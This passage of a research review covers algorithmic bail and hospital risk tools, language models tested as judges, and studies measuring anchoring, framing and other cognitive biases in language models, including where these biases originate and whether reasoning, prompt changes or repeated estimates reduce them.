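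Kleinberg and colleagues found the same pattern in New York. They also trained a program to predict the judges' decisions, and a release rule based on it did better than the judges, though not as well as the rule based on outcomes. On balance, whatever made judges depart from their usual practice made their decisions less accurate. Judges are often defended on the grounds that they notice things in the courtroom that no file contains, but if those observations had been useful, a program without them should have done worse.

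### When the outcome is skewed too

Training on outcomes helps only if the recorded outcome is the one people care about. American hospitals use software to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as a dedicated nurse. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using the records of about 50,000 patients. The software predicted each patient's medical costs, without using race or imitating doctors. Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for illness, since sick people cost more to treat.

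Costs also depend on who gets treated. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking those predictions would not have revealed a problem. But Black patients had to be sicker to qualify for the programme. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, they had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

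The researchers then trained new versions of the software on the same records, changing only what it learned to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the software predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers also tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

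Bail programs have a similar weakness if they predict rearrest. If two people commit the same offence, the one who lives on a heavily patrolled street is more likely to be arrested, so a program trained on arrests predicts policing as well as crime. Missed court dates are a better target in this respect because the court records them for everyone it releases, without police involvement. But they are an imperfect measure of flight, because the court records the same failure to appear for someone who leaves the country and someone who could not get the morning off work.

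### Judges with other aims

Judges may also have been weighing more than the risk the program predicts. A judge might believe that a man accused of rape would probably return to court and still jail him, because she considers the harm too great if she is wrong. Her emphasis on the charge would then reflect her values rather than an error about risk, whatever the statute told her to consider.

In its report on New York's judges, UChicago Crime Lab (2024) says that a judge makes a systematic prediction mistake if her decisions result from misestimating how likely certain groups of defendants are to miss court, given what the file records about them, and not from her preferences about which cases should have bail set. Nobody observes those preferences directly, but Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, found a way to test for mistakes without knowing them.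 The researcher specifies which facts a judge might care about for their own sake, such as the type of charge. Among defendants for whom those facts are the same, a judge who predicts well should not jail lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk ones. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes about risk. This supports Sunstein's general claim, but the estimate is a minimum that depends on which concerns the researcher counts as legitimate, and it doesn't show how much of the 24.7% comes from error.

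Kleinberg and colleagues answered the objection differently, by checking whether their rule did worse on other things judges might care about. The rule did not increase violent crime and did not have to increase racial disparities. According to Oxford Law Blogs, a version that matched the judges' overall detention rate jailed 29% of Black and Hispanic defendants, close to the judges' own figure. Another version, which allowed as many failures as the judges, jailed 40.8% fewer Black defendants and 44.6% fewer Hispanic defendants because it jailed far fewer people overall.

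Sunstein concludes that the program does not discriminate, at least in comparison with judges, which is a modest standard. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants in New York City, including those who were never released. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates to disparate impact, meaning that judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants who posed the same risk. A program trained to copy those decisions would inherit that social bias. Training on outcomes would not necessarily reproduce it, but matching the judges' racial totals does not prove that a program is free of it.

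Other critics doubt that statistical tools beat people. In a study by Dressel and Farid, 400 people recruited online each read short descriptions of 50 real defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, was right 65% of the time. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result. But in three other sets of cases the algorithms did better than people, and the gap was particularly large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. The similar accuracy of people and COMPAS therefore seems to depend on conditions that are rare in court, where judges seldom learn promptly whether they were right.

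### What judges do with a score

The New York gains were calculated as if the program's ranking decided who goes to jail. In practice, the judge sees a score and makes the decision. The American Constitution Society (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia that gave judges risk scores to keep low-risk offenders out of jail. The tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, yet incarceration rates barely changed.

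Judges can also follow a score selectively. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about a defendant's offence, record and social background, and some also received an estimate of how likely he was to reoffend. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poorer ones. Without the estimate, affluent defendants were 13.7 percentage points more likely to be jailed than poorer ones, but with it they were 16.8 points less likely.

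The two results show that an accurate prediction can fail to change decisions, or can shift them against poorer defendants, though neither shows that the scores were biased. The 24.7% is therefore an estimate of what a ranking could achieve if people followed it. Giving judges less freedom to depart from the score, as supporters of the tools might suggest, would protect the gains, but nobody would then review the choice of target case by case, despite all the problems with arrests and costs.

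### Language models in the judge's seat

A language model is trained on text that includes judges' opinions, so it learns mostly from the reasons judges gave in public. It therefore fits neither of the two designs. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested how this affects one human bias. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn.

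The case came in four versions. The defendant had either expressed deep regret and worked for reconciliation after the war, or ridiculed the tribunal and shown no remorse. Separately, the file contained a precedent that supported either upholding or overturning his conviction. The legal question was whether he had directed his support specifically towards the crimes. The precedent was relevant to that question, but the experiment's designers considered his later conduct irrelevant.

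When the precedent supported conviction, the judges upheld the conviction every time for the unsympathetic defendant but only 40% of the time for the sympathetic one. GPT-4o upheld it in 24 of 25 runs for the unsympathetic defendant and in all 25 for the sympathetic one. Across all four versions of the case, the model followed precedent and sympathy made no significant difference. The same was true of the 91 students in the earlier research. Tests on many other language models largely confirmed the result.

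The judges' written explanations suggest why the model did not share their bias. The judges gave standard legal reasons and never mentioned sympathy, even though it had influenced their decisions. Posner and Saran point out that training on published opinions would therefore be unlikely to teach a model to consider sympathy. A program trained only on the facts and verdict of each case could still learn the pattern, just as the New York imitator could learn to give the charge too much weight.

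It is harder to say whether GPT-4o judged better. Some legal scholars think that judges should soften the law when it leads to an unjust result, and a judge might reasonably treat remorse as evidence about what the defendant had intended. The human sample was also small once divided among four versions, and the judges, oddly, upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent was against it. The 100 runs of GPT-4o are repeated samples from one model, so they are not equivalent to 100 independent judges. The model also tended somewhat to uphold convictions even against precedent, which may be a bias of its own.

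Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, found more mixed results with five models from 2025. In a discrimination case based on a real one, models awarded employees 1.6 to 3 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, compared with 3 times for people. An expert witness's university also affected the models much less than it affects people. But the models were more inclined than people to rate victims as morally good. They rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with 0.5 points for people. The human figures came from earlier studies with different cases, and each model answered each question only about ten times, so small differences mean little.

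The variation between answers was more striking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded between $20 million and $325 million for the same discrimination case. Sunstein could describe the bail program as free of noise because it always returns the same score for the same file. A chatbot normally draws each answer partly at random, so two defendants with identical files may get different answers, as they might from two judges. Averaging many runs would make the awards more consistent but would not remove the extra sympathy for victims.

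## Where language models get anchoring and framing effects

A developer who finds an anchoring effect in a chatbot needs to know which stage of training to change. The effect may come from the pretraining text or from the smaller set of requests and replies used in fine-tuning. The user's message may also strengthen or weaken it. To separate these sources, researchers need a way to score the same bias in many models, and then an experiment that changes one source at a time.

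### A benchmark of 30,000 tests

Several studies on this question use the test collection by Malberg and colleagues, who started from a list of 188 human biases. They kept the 30 that management publications mentioned most, leaving out a few that they could not test or that duplicated others. For each bias, they wrote a control template and a treatment template with gaps for the details. GPT-4o filled the gaps to fit 200 management scenarios, five times each, which gave 1,000 tests per bias.

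In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. In the control version, the model chooses one of eleven allocation levels, from 0% to 100%. The treatment version is identical, except that the model must first answer whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A program drew the 87 at random, so it is unrelated to the right budget.

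The framing tests use a seven-point rating scale. One version of each test gives a favourable percentage and the other gives its complement, such as 80% of deliveries arriving on time or 20% arriving late.

In its usual form, the benchmark's score divides the shift between the two answers by the larger answer, while Kraishan's formula divides it by the length of the scale. On a seven-point scale, a move from 4 to 5 scores 0.20 on the benchmark and 0.17 with Kraishan's formula. A move from 1 to 2 scores 0.50 on the benchmark but still 0.17 with Kraishan's formula. The sizes of the two scores are therefore not comparable.

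Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and earlier, so their results are dated. The models' bias scores averaged 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring, while a program that answered at random scored about zero on both. Neither size nor general ability clearly predicted how biased a model was. The models preferred change to the status quo, the reverse of the usual human bias.

Kraishan's models also reversed the framing effect, but on only five of these tests and with a different formula, so the contrast is weak evidence that framing effects have changed between model generations.

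The tests seem mostly sound. In a manual check of 300, three had flaws that could affect their logic. But one model supplied the details for all the tests, so any peculiarity in its writing may recur throughout. Knipper and colleagues reduced this risk by building their tests from 220 scenarios that psychologists had written.

### Early evidence against fine-tuning

The first comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning suggested that fine-tuning caused their cognitive biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested now-obsolete models, including GPT-3, on biases that psychologists have long studied.

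One was the certainty effect, an excessive attraction to outcomes that are guaranteed. Suppose someone can have either an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain. In a second choice, the options are a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with every probability divided by four. If $u$ is the value the person places on a prize, then

$$0.8\,u(4000) > u(3000) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad 0.2\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000).$$

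By this standard, she should pick the same prize both times, however cautious she is. Many people instead take the certain $3,000 in the first choice and the $4,000 gamble in the second. A model's score is the share of answers in which it picks the smaller prize when that prize is certain, minus the share in which it picks the smaller prize when that prize is not certain.

Another was belief bias, in which people are more likely to judge an argument valid if they find its conclusion believable. For example, all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, but it does not follow that some diamonds are transparent. People often accept such arguments because they agree with the conclusion, and they do better when invented words replace "diamonds" and "gems". The belief score in the table below is the model's accuracy on valid arguments with believable conclusions minus its accuracy on valid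 arguments about invented things.

| Pretrained model | Certainty effect before fine-tuning | Certainty effect after | Belief bias before fine-tuning | Belief bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| T5-11B | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.04 | −0.32 |

The first three rows come from Itzhak and colleagues, and both biases grew in all of them. The fine-tuned GPT-3 in the table was also trained on human ratings. An earlier version without that stage scored 0.24 on the certainty effect. This suggests that training on ratings added to the bias, although OpenAI did not publish all the differences between the two versions.

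However, a low score before fine-tuning does not prove that the bias was absent. A pretrained model continues text and often fails to answer the question, so the researchers had to infer its choice from the probability it gave to each possible answer. In another of their tests, the pretrained GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option, and a model that chooses without regard to the options' content cannot show a bias about that content.

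When Itzhak and colleagues put a few examples of unrelated choices in the prompt to show the pretrained Mistral-7B what kind of answer they wanted, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the fine-tuned version. This suggests that fine-tuning can reveal a bias the pretrained model already has. But the other pretrained models' scores stayed low even with examples, and the researchers left the origin of the biases open.

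### Swapping the instruction data

The last row of the table comes from *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, in which Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky returned to the question with a more direct test. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because both models' training data are public and fine-tuning had moved their certainty and belief scores in opposite directions. After training on T5's instruction data, OLMo should behave like T5 if instruction data cause these biases, or keep its own pattern if the biases come from pretraining.

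T5 is usually instruction-tuned on Flan, which consists of single questions and answers drawn from more than 1,000 language tasks, and OLMo on Tulu-2, which consists of conversations between users and assistants. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each dataset. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, to see how much the scores varied by chance. They then scored the twelve resulting models on 32 biases: the 30 in the benchmark, the certainty effect, and belief bias on valid arguments.

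A model's 32 scores can serve as coordinates, so that models with similar biases lie close together. The researchers sorted the models into two groups, first by pretrained model and then by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping fitted. One of their measures was the silhouette score. If a model lies at an average distance $a$ from the others in its own group and $b$ from those in the other group, its score is

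$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A value near 1 means the model clearly belongs with its group, and a value near 0 means it would fit equally well in either. The average was 0.104 for the grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for the grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. A standard clustering program given only the models' scores found two groups that fitted no better by this measure than the grouping by pretrained model. A finer comparison, using scores on separate scenarios, gave 0.066 for pretrained model and 0.034 for instruction data. Both were better than chance, so the instruction data also had some effect.

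Changing the pretrained model thus altered the overall pattern of biases more than changing the instruction data did, but all of these silhouette scores are small. Models built on the same pretrained model were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models built on different ones. The contrast is clearer in the averages for individual biases.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
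|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Framing depended heavily on the pretrained model and hardly at all on the instruction data. Across all twelve runs, belief bias was negative for OLMo and positive for T5. The evidence on anchoring is weaker. Both of OLMo's average benchmark scores were within 0.088 of zero, which the researchers treat as no bias. T5's three runs on Tulu-2 scored 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01, so a developer who had trained only the third would have concluded that T5 does not anchor.

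OLMo's negative belief score does not mean that it reasons better than T5, because OLMo recognised valid arguments less often when they were about real things. On invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, fine-tuning raised OLMo's score from 0.00 to 0.53, so its bias matched the human one, as T5's did. Both results would follow if fine-tuning had made OLMo more likely to call any argument about real things invalid.

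### How far the result reaches

To save computing time, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Lighter training may preserve more of the pretrained model's behaviour, which would make the results more likely to support their conclusion.

Their own figures give some reason to think that full fine-tuning affects framing more than the swap suggests. Flan-T5, the fully fine-tuned version of T5, scored 0.44 for framing and 0.33 for anchoring, while the low-cost versions meant to reproduce it averaged 0.11 and 0.15. Its framing score is closer to OLMo's than to the low-cost versions' average. Across all the biases, the low-cost models' average scores correlated with the original's at 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo.

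A second comparison avoided LoRA by using six models that independent teams had already fully fine-tuned. They were built on Llama 2 or Mistral, two other open models, and tuned on either Tulu-2 or a collection of chatbot conversations called ShareGPT. The models again clustered more closely by pretrained model than by instruction data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014. The agreement is encouraging, but six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the grouping by pretrained model would score best by chance a tenth of the time.

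Both comparisons used small pretrained models released between about 2019 and early 2024. Current models are far more capable and get much more training after pretraining. The swap also covered only instruction data, and other kinds of later training may matter more for some biases, such as the preference for inaction that chat fine-tuning appears to create.

The experiment also does not show that the framing effect came from human writing. OLMo and T5 differ in both internal design and pretraining text, and the researchers did not retrain either model on altered text because that would have been too expensive. They say the effect could come from the choice of texts, how developers filter them, or how a model splits words into pieces. The bias would be inherited in the full sense if it came from the choice of texts, but not if it came from word splitting, which is an engineering decision.

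If the result holds for larger models, better instruction examples alone will not remove these biases. Developers would have to change the pretraining or correct for the biases when the model is in use, for example with different prompts or longer reasoning.

### What a biased user adds

Benchmark questions usually come without earlier conversation, but real users often explain their own view before asking. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether a bias in the user's message affects the model's answer to a later question. They took nine biases from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues and tested eight models, all from 2024, so their figures also describe an earlier generation.

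Each model answered the control and treatment versions of a question under three conditions. The first had no earlier message. In the second, a user had made a neutral remark about the situation and the model had acknowledged it. In the third, the user's remark showed a particular bias, such as excessive optimism about a deadline. A language model wrote the remarks, and three models checked that each sounded natural and showed the intended bias more strongly than any other. Each pairing of a bias in the user with a bias in the question had 300 remarks, for a total of 24,300.

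The neutral remark separates the effect of having a conversation at all from the effect of what the user says. Let $m_0$, $m_n$ and $m_b$ be the bias scores with no remark, a neutral remark and a biased remark. Then

$$|m_b|-|m_0| = \big(|m_n|-|m_0|\big)+\big(|m_b|-|m_n|\big).$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the average size of the bias was 0.350 without a remark, 0.436 after a neutral remark and 0.401 after a biased one. Adding a neutral conversation increased the bias by 0.086, and replacing its content with biased content reduced it by 0.035, leaving a net increase of 0.051.

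Six of the eight models were more biased after a biased remark than with no remark, by 0.022 to 0.051. In most cases this was because any remark increased the bias, though a biased remark increased it less than a neutral one did. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that models trained to avoid biased reasoning resist it when a user states it openly. For GPT-4o, the increase from having a remark and the decrease from its biased content cancelled out. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, both effects were reversed. A neutral remark reduced its bias by 0.101, and biased content added back 0.037.

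Users generally did not pass their own bias on to the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the biased content changed the score by −0.020 when the user's bias matched the one in the question and by −0.026 when it did not, a difference easily explained by chance. The other models gave similar results. The user's remarks had almost no effect on anchoring.

The exception was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. It grew in all eight models whichever bias the user showed. In at least seven, it grew more after the user showed the planning fallacy than expected from the effects of other biased remarks. Weerasekara and colleagues point out that an optimistic schedule is less noticeable than an extreme claim, so it may not trigger the same resistance.

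These effects are small and hard to interpret because the measure ignores the sign of the score, so a model that moves further in the opposite direction from people also counts as more biased. The paper also describes its scoring in two different ways, as the benchmark's continuous formula and as three fixed levels, so a difference of 0.02 deserves little weight. The remarks were artificial and each conversation was short, which leaves open what happens when a real user argues for her view over many messages.

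The study also did not test whether an assistant carries out a biased request, such as one from the traveller who has anchored on 400 pounds.

### The same tasks in English, Hebrew and Russian

The language of the question can also matter. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) gave three tasks to 169 people and to the August 2025 default free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each person answered in one of three languages, while the models answered in all three, repeating every task in each language as many times as there were people who answered in it. The study did not cover anchoring or framing, so it bears on them only indirectly.

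Two of the tasks tested for availability bias. One asked whether the letter R, or its equivalent, is more common as the first or third letter of a word. It is more common as the third letter in English, Hebrew and Russian, but words that start with it come to mind more easily. The other task asked whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. In large collections of text, "no" is more common in English and Hebrew, and "yes" is more common in Russian.

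The third task tested confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a rule instead of evidence that could refute it. In it, an airline agent must make sure everyone leaving the United States shows a passport. The agent should check the passenger flying to London and the one who showed only an identity card. Checking where the passenger with a passport is going cannot reveal a violation, although it may seem relevant.

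| Task and language | People correct | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter R, English | 24% | 59% | 72% | 95% |
| Letter R, Hebrew | 24% | 71% | 72% | 100% |
| Letter R, Russian | 36% | 94% | 43% | 70% |
| Yes or no, English | 28% | 3% | 19% | 34% |
| Yes or no, Hebrew | 67% | 84% | 100% | 98% |
| Yes or no, Russian | 19% | 92% | 100% | 30% |
| Passport, English | 19% | 84% | 93% | 100% |
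| Passport, Hebrew | 29% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| Passport, Russian | 49% | 45% | 100% | 100% |

All three models got the most answers right in Hebrew, although they were probably trained on far more English text. No model was consistently the best, and doing well in English did not guarantee doing well in Russian. So a bias that comes from pretraining can still vary with the language the user writes in.

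Some of the variation probably comes from the tasks. The Hebrew word for "no" also means "not", so it is easy to pick as the more common word, and people, too, did much better on that question in Hebrew. In English, someone who thinks of "no" only as an answer to a question may forget phrases such as "no money", so an error may reflect how the respondent understood the question.

Grander and colleagues used only one wording of each task in each language, so they could not separate the effect of the language from the effect of the wording. GPT-4o dropped from 84% on the passport task in English to 45% in Russian, but a confusing translation is less likely to explain this drop because people did better on the Russian version.

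## Whether longer reasoning, prompts or repeated estimates remove the bias

Developers can try to reduce a model's bias without retraining it by letting it reason for longer, rewording the request, or averaging several of its estimates. The case for longer reasoning comes from a theory in psychology that attributes anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower thinking can correct. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can often limit its length in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

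Kraishan tested this theory on seven models released since 2025, from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each family had a reasoning model and a counterpart that answered directly. For GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off. The 30 vignettes, five for each of six biases, came from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The biases were anchoring, framing, availability, confirmation bias, loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain) and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan because of what one has already invested). The experiment used 12,350 model calls, with reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens.

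The amount of reasoning the models did was not closely tied to the token limits. Claude averaged 437 tokens under the lowest limit and only 620 under the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 under every limit, while DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit, 1,024 tokens, in 79% of calls. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

Reasoning models were slightly more biased than their counterparts in all four families, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = .157). The size of the bias score, ignoring its sign, was 0.031 higher on average (95% CI −0.010 to +0.074). Even the low end of that interval would mean a reduction of only 0.010, which is small compared with the average scores of 0.24 to 0.30 in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

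Bias also did not reliably fall in any model as the model reasoned more. Claude provides the cleanest test because its reasoning ranged from zero to about 800 tokens. The size of its bias stayed about the same across that range. No model averaged more than about 3,400 reasoning tokens on any question, so the effect of much longer reasoning is untested.

### Biases that ran the wrong way

If language models inherit biases from human text, their errors should run in the human direction. In Kraishan's results, only anchoring did.

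| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | p-value, corrected for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |

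Framing was the only bias that reliably reversed. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment also had negative averages in all seven models, but five vignettes per bias are too few to establish a general reversal. Testing more models on the same five vignettes does not help much, because an oddity in one vignette can affect every model. Loss aversion has the largest average but one of the weakest results, because the size of the effect varied so much across its five vignettes.

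Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have overcorrected the models. Many people refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, although the bet is worth $5 on average. A model trained to give "rational" answers might accept every such bet, and so appear to have the opposite of loss aversion. This explanation works less well for framing, because a model that only calculated averages would ignore the wording and score zero.

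Familiarity with textbook examples may also affect whether a model shows the bias. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. One problem asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev answered the well-known version correctly all 500 times and an edited version wrongly all 500 times.

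Jev's framing results changed direction too. In the classic version, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points, as expected from people. In an edited version, the same change lowered it by 11 points. Jev still chose the certain option almost every time, so a test that recorded only its choices would have missed most of this. The experiment used only one edited scenario, so it cannot show that familiarity caused the difference, but a human-like result on a famous problem is weak evidence of how a model will respond to new ones.

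The type of framing test also matters. In the benchmark's framing vignettes, the model gives a rating, while in the disease problem it chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested the second type on models that answered without a separate reasoning stage. All six followed the human pattern, choosing the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the text described losses rather than gains.

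A difference in scoring could also explain the reversals. In its basic form, Malberg and colleagues' benchmark formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan does the reverse. If Kraishan used the benchmark's values for the direction $k$ unchanged, human-like shifts would get negative scores. Anchoring could be an exception, because the benchmark's formula can also measure each answer's distance from a reference value, such as the anchor.

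Kraishan states that a positive score always means a bias in the human direction, so the analysis may already allow for this. The code and data are public, but until someone checks them, the reversals are weak evidence that models don't inherit human biases, especially since Malberg and colleagues found a positive average for framing. The comparison between reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts is unaffected because it ignores the sign of the scores.

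### Where reasoning does help

Other experiments suggest that reasoning reduces bias when the question has an answer the model can calculate. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. The choices of the leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal agent that always picks the highest average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Whether the text described gains or losses hardly affected the reasoning models' choices. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematics was the main cause of the difference between models. However, the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, and many real decisions have no payoff to calculate.

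The same model can be much more sensitive to wording in one task than in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the reasoning models that wording hardly affected in the gambles. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked it and six other models for advice on medical, financial, legal and career decisions, such as whether to accept a treatment with a given chance of success. Gemini's recommendation changed in 33% of cases when the prompt stated the chance of failure instead, close to the average for all seven models.

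The evidence on whether reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on 100 questions and found a marked anchoring effect on 22% to 61% of them, depending on the model. The two reasoning models had the lowest rates, 22% and 25%, but GPT-4o was close behind at 27%. The reasoning models were also among the largest tested, and larger models generally did better. Unlike Kraishan's matched pairs, this comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of model size.

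Written reasoning can make a bias worse. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models chose between options with and without first explaining their reasoning. When they explained first, the estimated effect of an option's position in the list grew in all four models and changed direction in one.

### Rewording the request

Kraishan also tested adding one line to the anchoring prompts that told the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, by an average of 1.5 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%, or about a tenth of the original effect. The reduction was just short of statistical significance (p = .057).

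Five vignettes can hardly do better than this, even when they all agree. If the instruction had no effect, each vignette would be equally likely to move either way, and the probability of all five moving the same way would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625.$$

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth testing on more questions. The experiment did not compare it with other added instructions, so the improvement may not depend on restating the numbers.

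The evidence for a remedy against framing is much stronger. Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on 32 scenarios with three models. When the prompt gave only the chance of success or only the chance of failure, the recommendation differed between the two wordings in 34.2% of cases. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them reduced this to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt, for example a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, reduced it to 6.7%. A model's advice changed about as often (7.1%) when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

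Nearly all the changes in advice were to or from "uncertain", and few were from "yes" to "no". These changes still matter to a patient who hears "no" from an assistant that would otherwise have answered "uncertain". Consistent advice can be bad, however, and most of the scenarios had no agreed correct answer. A developer who adopts the remedy also needs a reliable way to find the probability in whatever a user writes and add its counterpart.

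Giving the model more background information reduced the bias less reliably. Chandramouli and Gernand let each model read up to four short cards about the options before choosing. GPT-4.1's framing gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's was 60 points without cards and 66 with four. Most of the cards also gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so a smaller gap could partly reflect those reasons rather than less bias.

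General warnings have mixed effects. *CogBias* tested instructions, such as one to think carefully and rely on objective facts, on three models from 2024. The instructions made the models' choices between survey answers much less dependent on the order of the options, improving a measure of this by 40.5 points. But on judgement biases such as anchoring and sunk costs, accuracy fell by 4.4 points. A developer who tested the instructions only on option order would miss this decline.

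### Several estimates in one answer

Five estimates in a single answer are not independent, because the model writes each number after seeing the previous ones. Asking for five might still help if it led the model to consider a wider range of possibilities.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether asking for several estimates reduces bias in six model configurations. The prompt asked for five estimates, each weighted by its likelihood of being right, and Jhang took the weighted average. One model was asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It estimated 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The weighted average was 1.925%, compared with 2% when the model gave a single estimate.

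For anchoring, Jhang took questions with known answers and set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. The anchoring index was

$$\frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor})-\ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor})-\ln(\text{low anchor})}.$$

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates differed by the same ratio as the anchors. With one estimate, Qwen3-8B, a small model, had an index of 0.946, and its estimates were typically about 115% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. With five estimates, the index fell to 0.338 and the difference to about 32%. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model that barely anchored with one estimate, using five raised the index from 0.039 to 0.197 and the difference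 from about 3% to 17%. These two comparisons were descriptive, and Jhang had not preregistered them.

Of the 45 registered tests, 11 found a reliable effect. The tests also covered other biases and some effects with no remedy applied. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates increased its average error by 10.7 points when the prompt stated that an event had happened, so that the correct probability was 100%.

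A later experiment compared four ways of answering across four models, and the averages weighted each model equally. In the first task, the models had to update a probability given new evidence. In the second, they had to combine the rates of two groups, stated as either success rates or failure rates.

| Way of answering | Average error when updating a probability | Gap between success and failure wording |
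|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 5.05 points | 9.22 points |
| Arithmetic in steps, then one estimate | 0.76 points | 0.00 points |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 points | 0.16 points |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 points | 4.04 points |

Doing the arithmetic in steps removed the framing effect completely, which supports the view that reasoning helps when there is something to calculate. Asking for several estimates also reduced the framing effect but made the updated probabilities less accurate. Asking for weights made the results worse mainly because it changed the models' estimates, since applying the weights to estimates already given made almost no difference.

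The wording of the steps matters too. In an earlier exploratory stage, Jhang asked models to write down a starting figure, an adjustment for the evidence and a final estimate. On response scales other than 0 to 100, this cut one large model's framing gap from 22 to 11 points but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 13 to 33.

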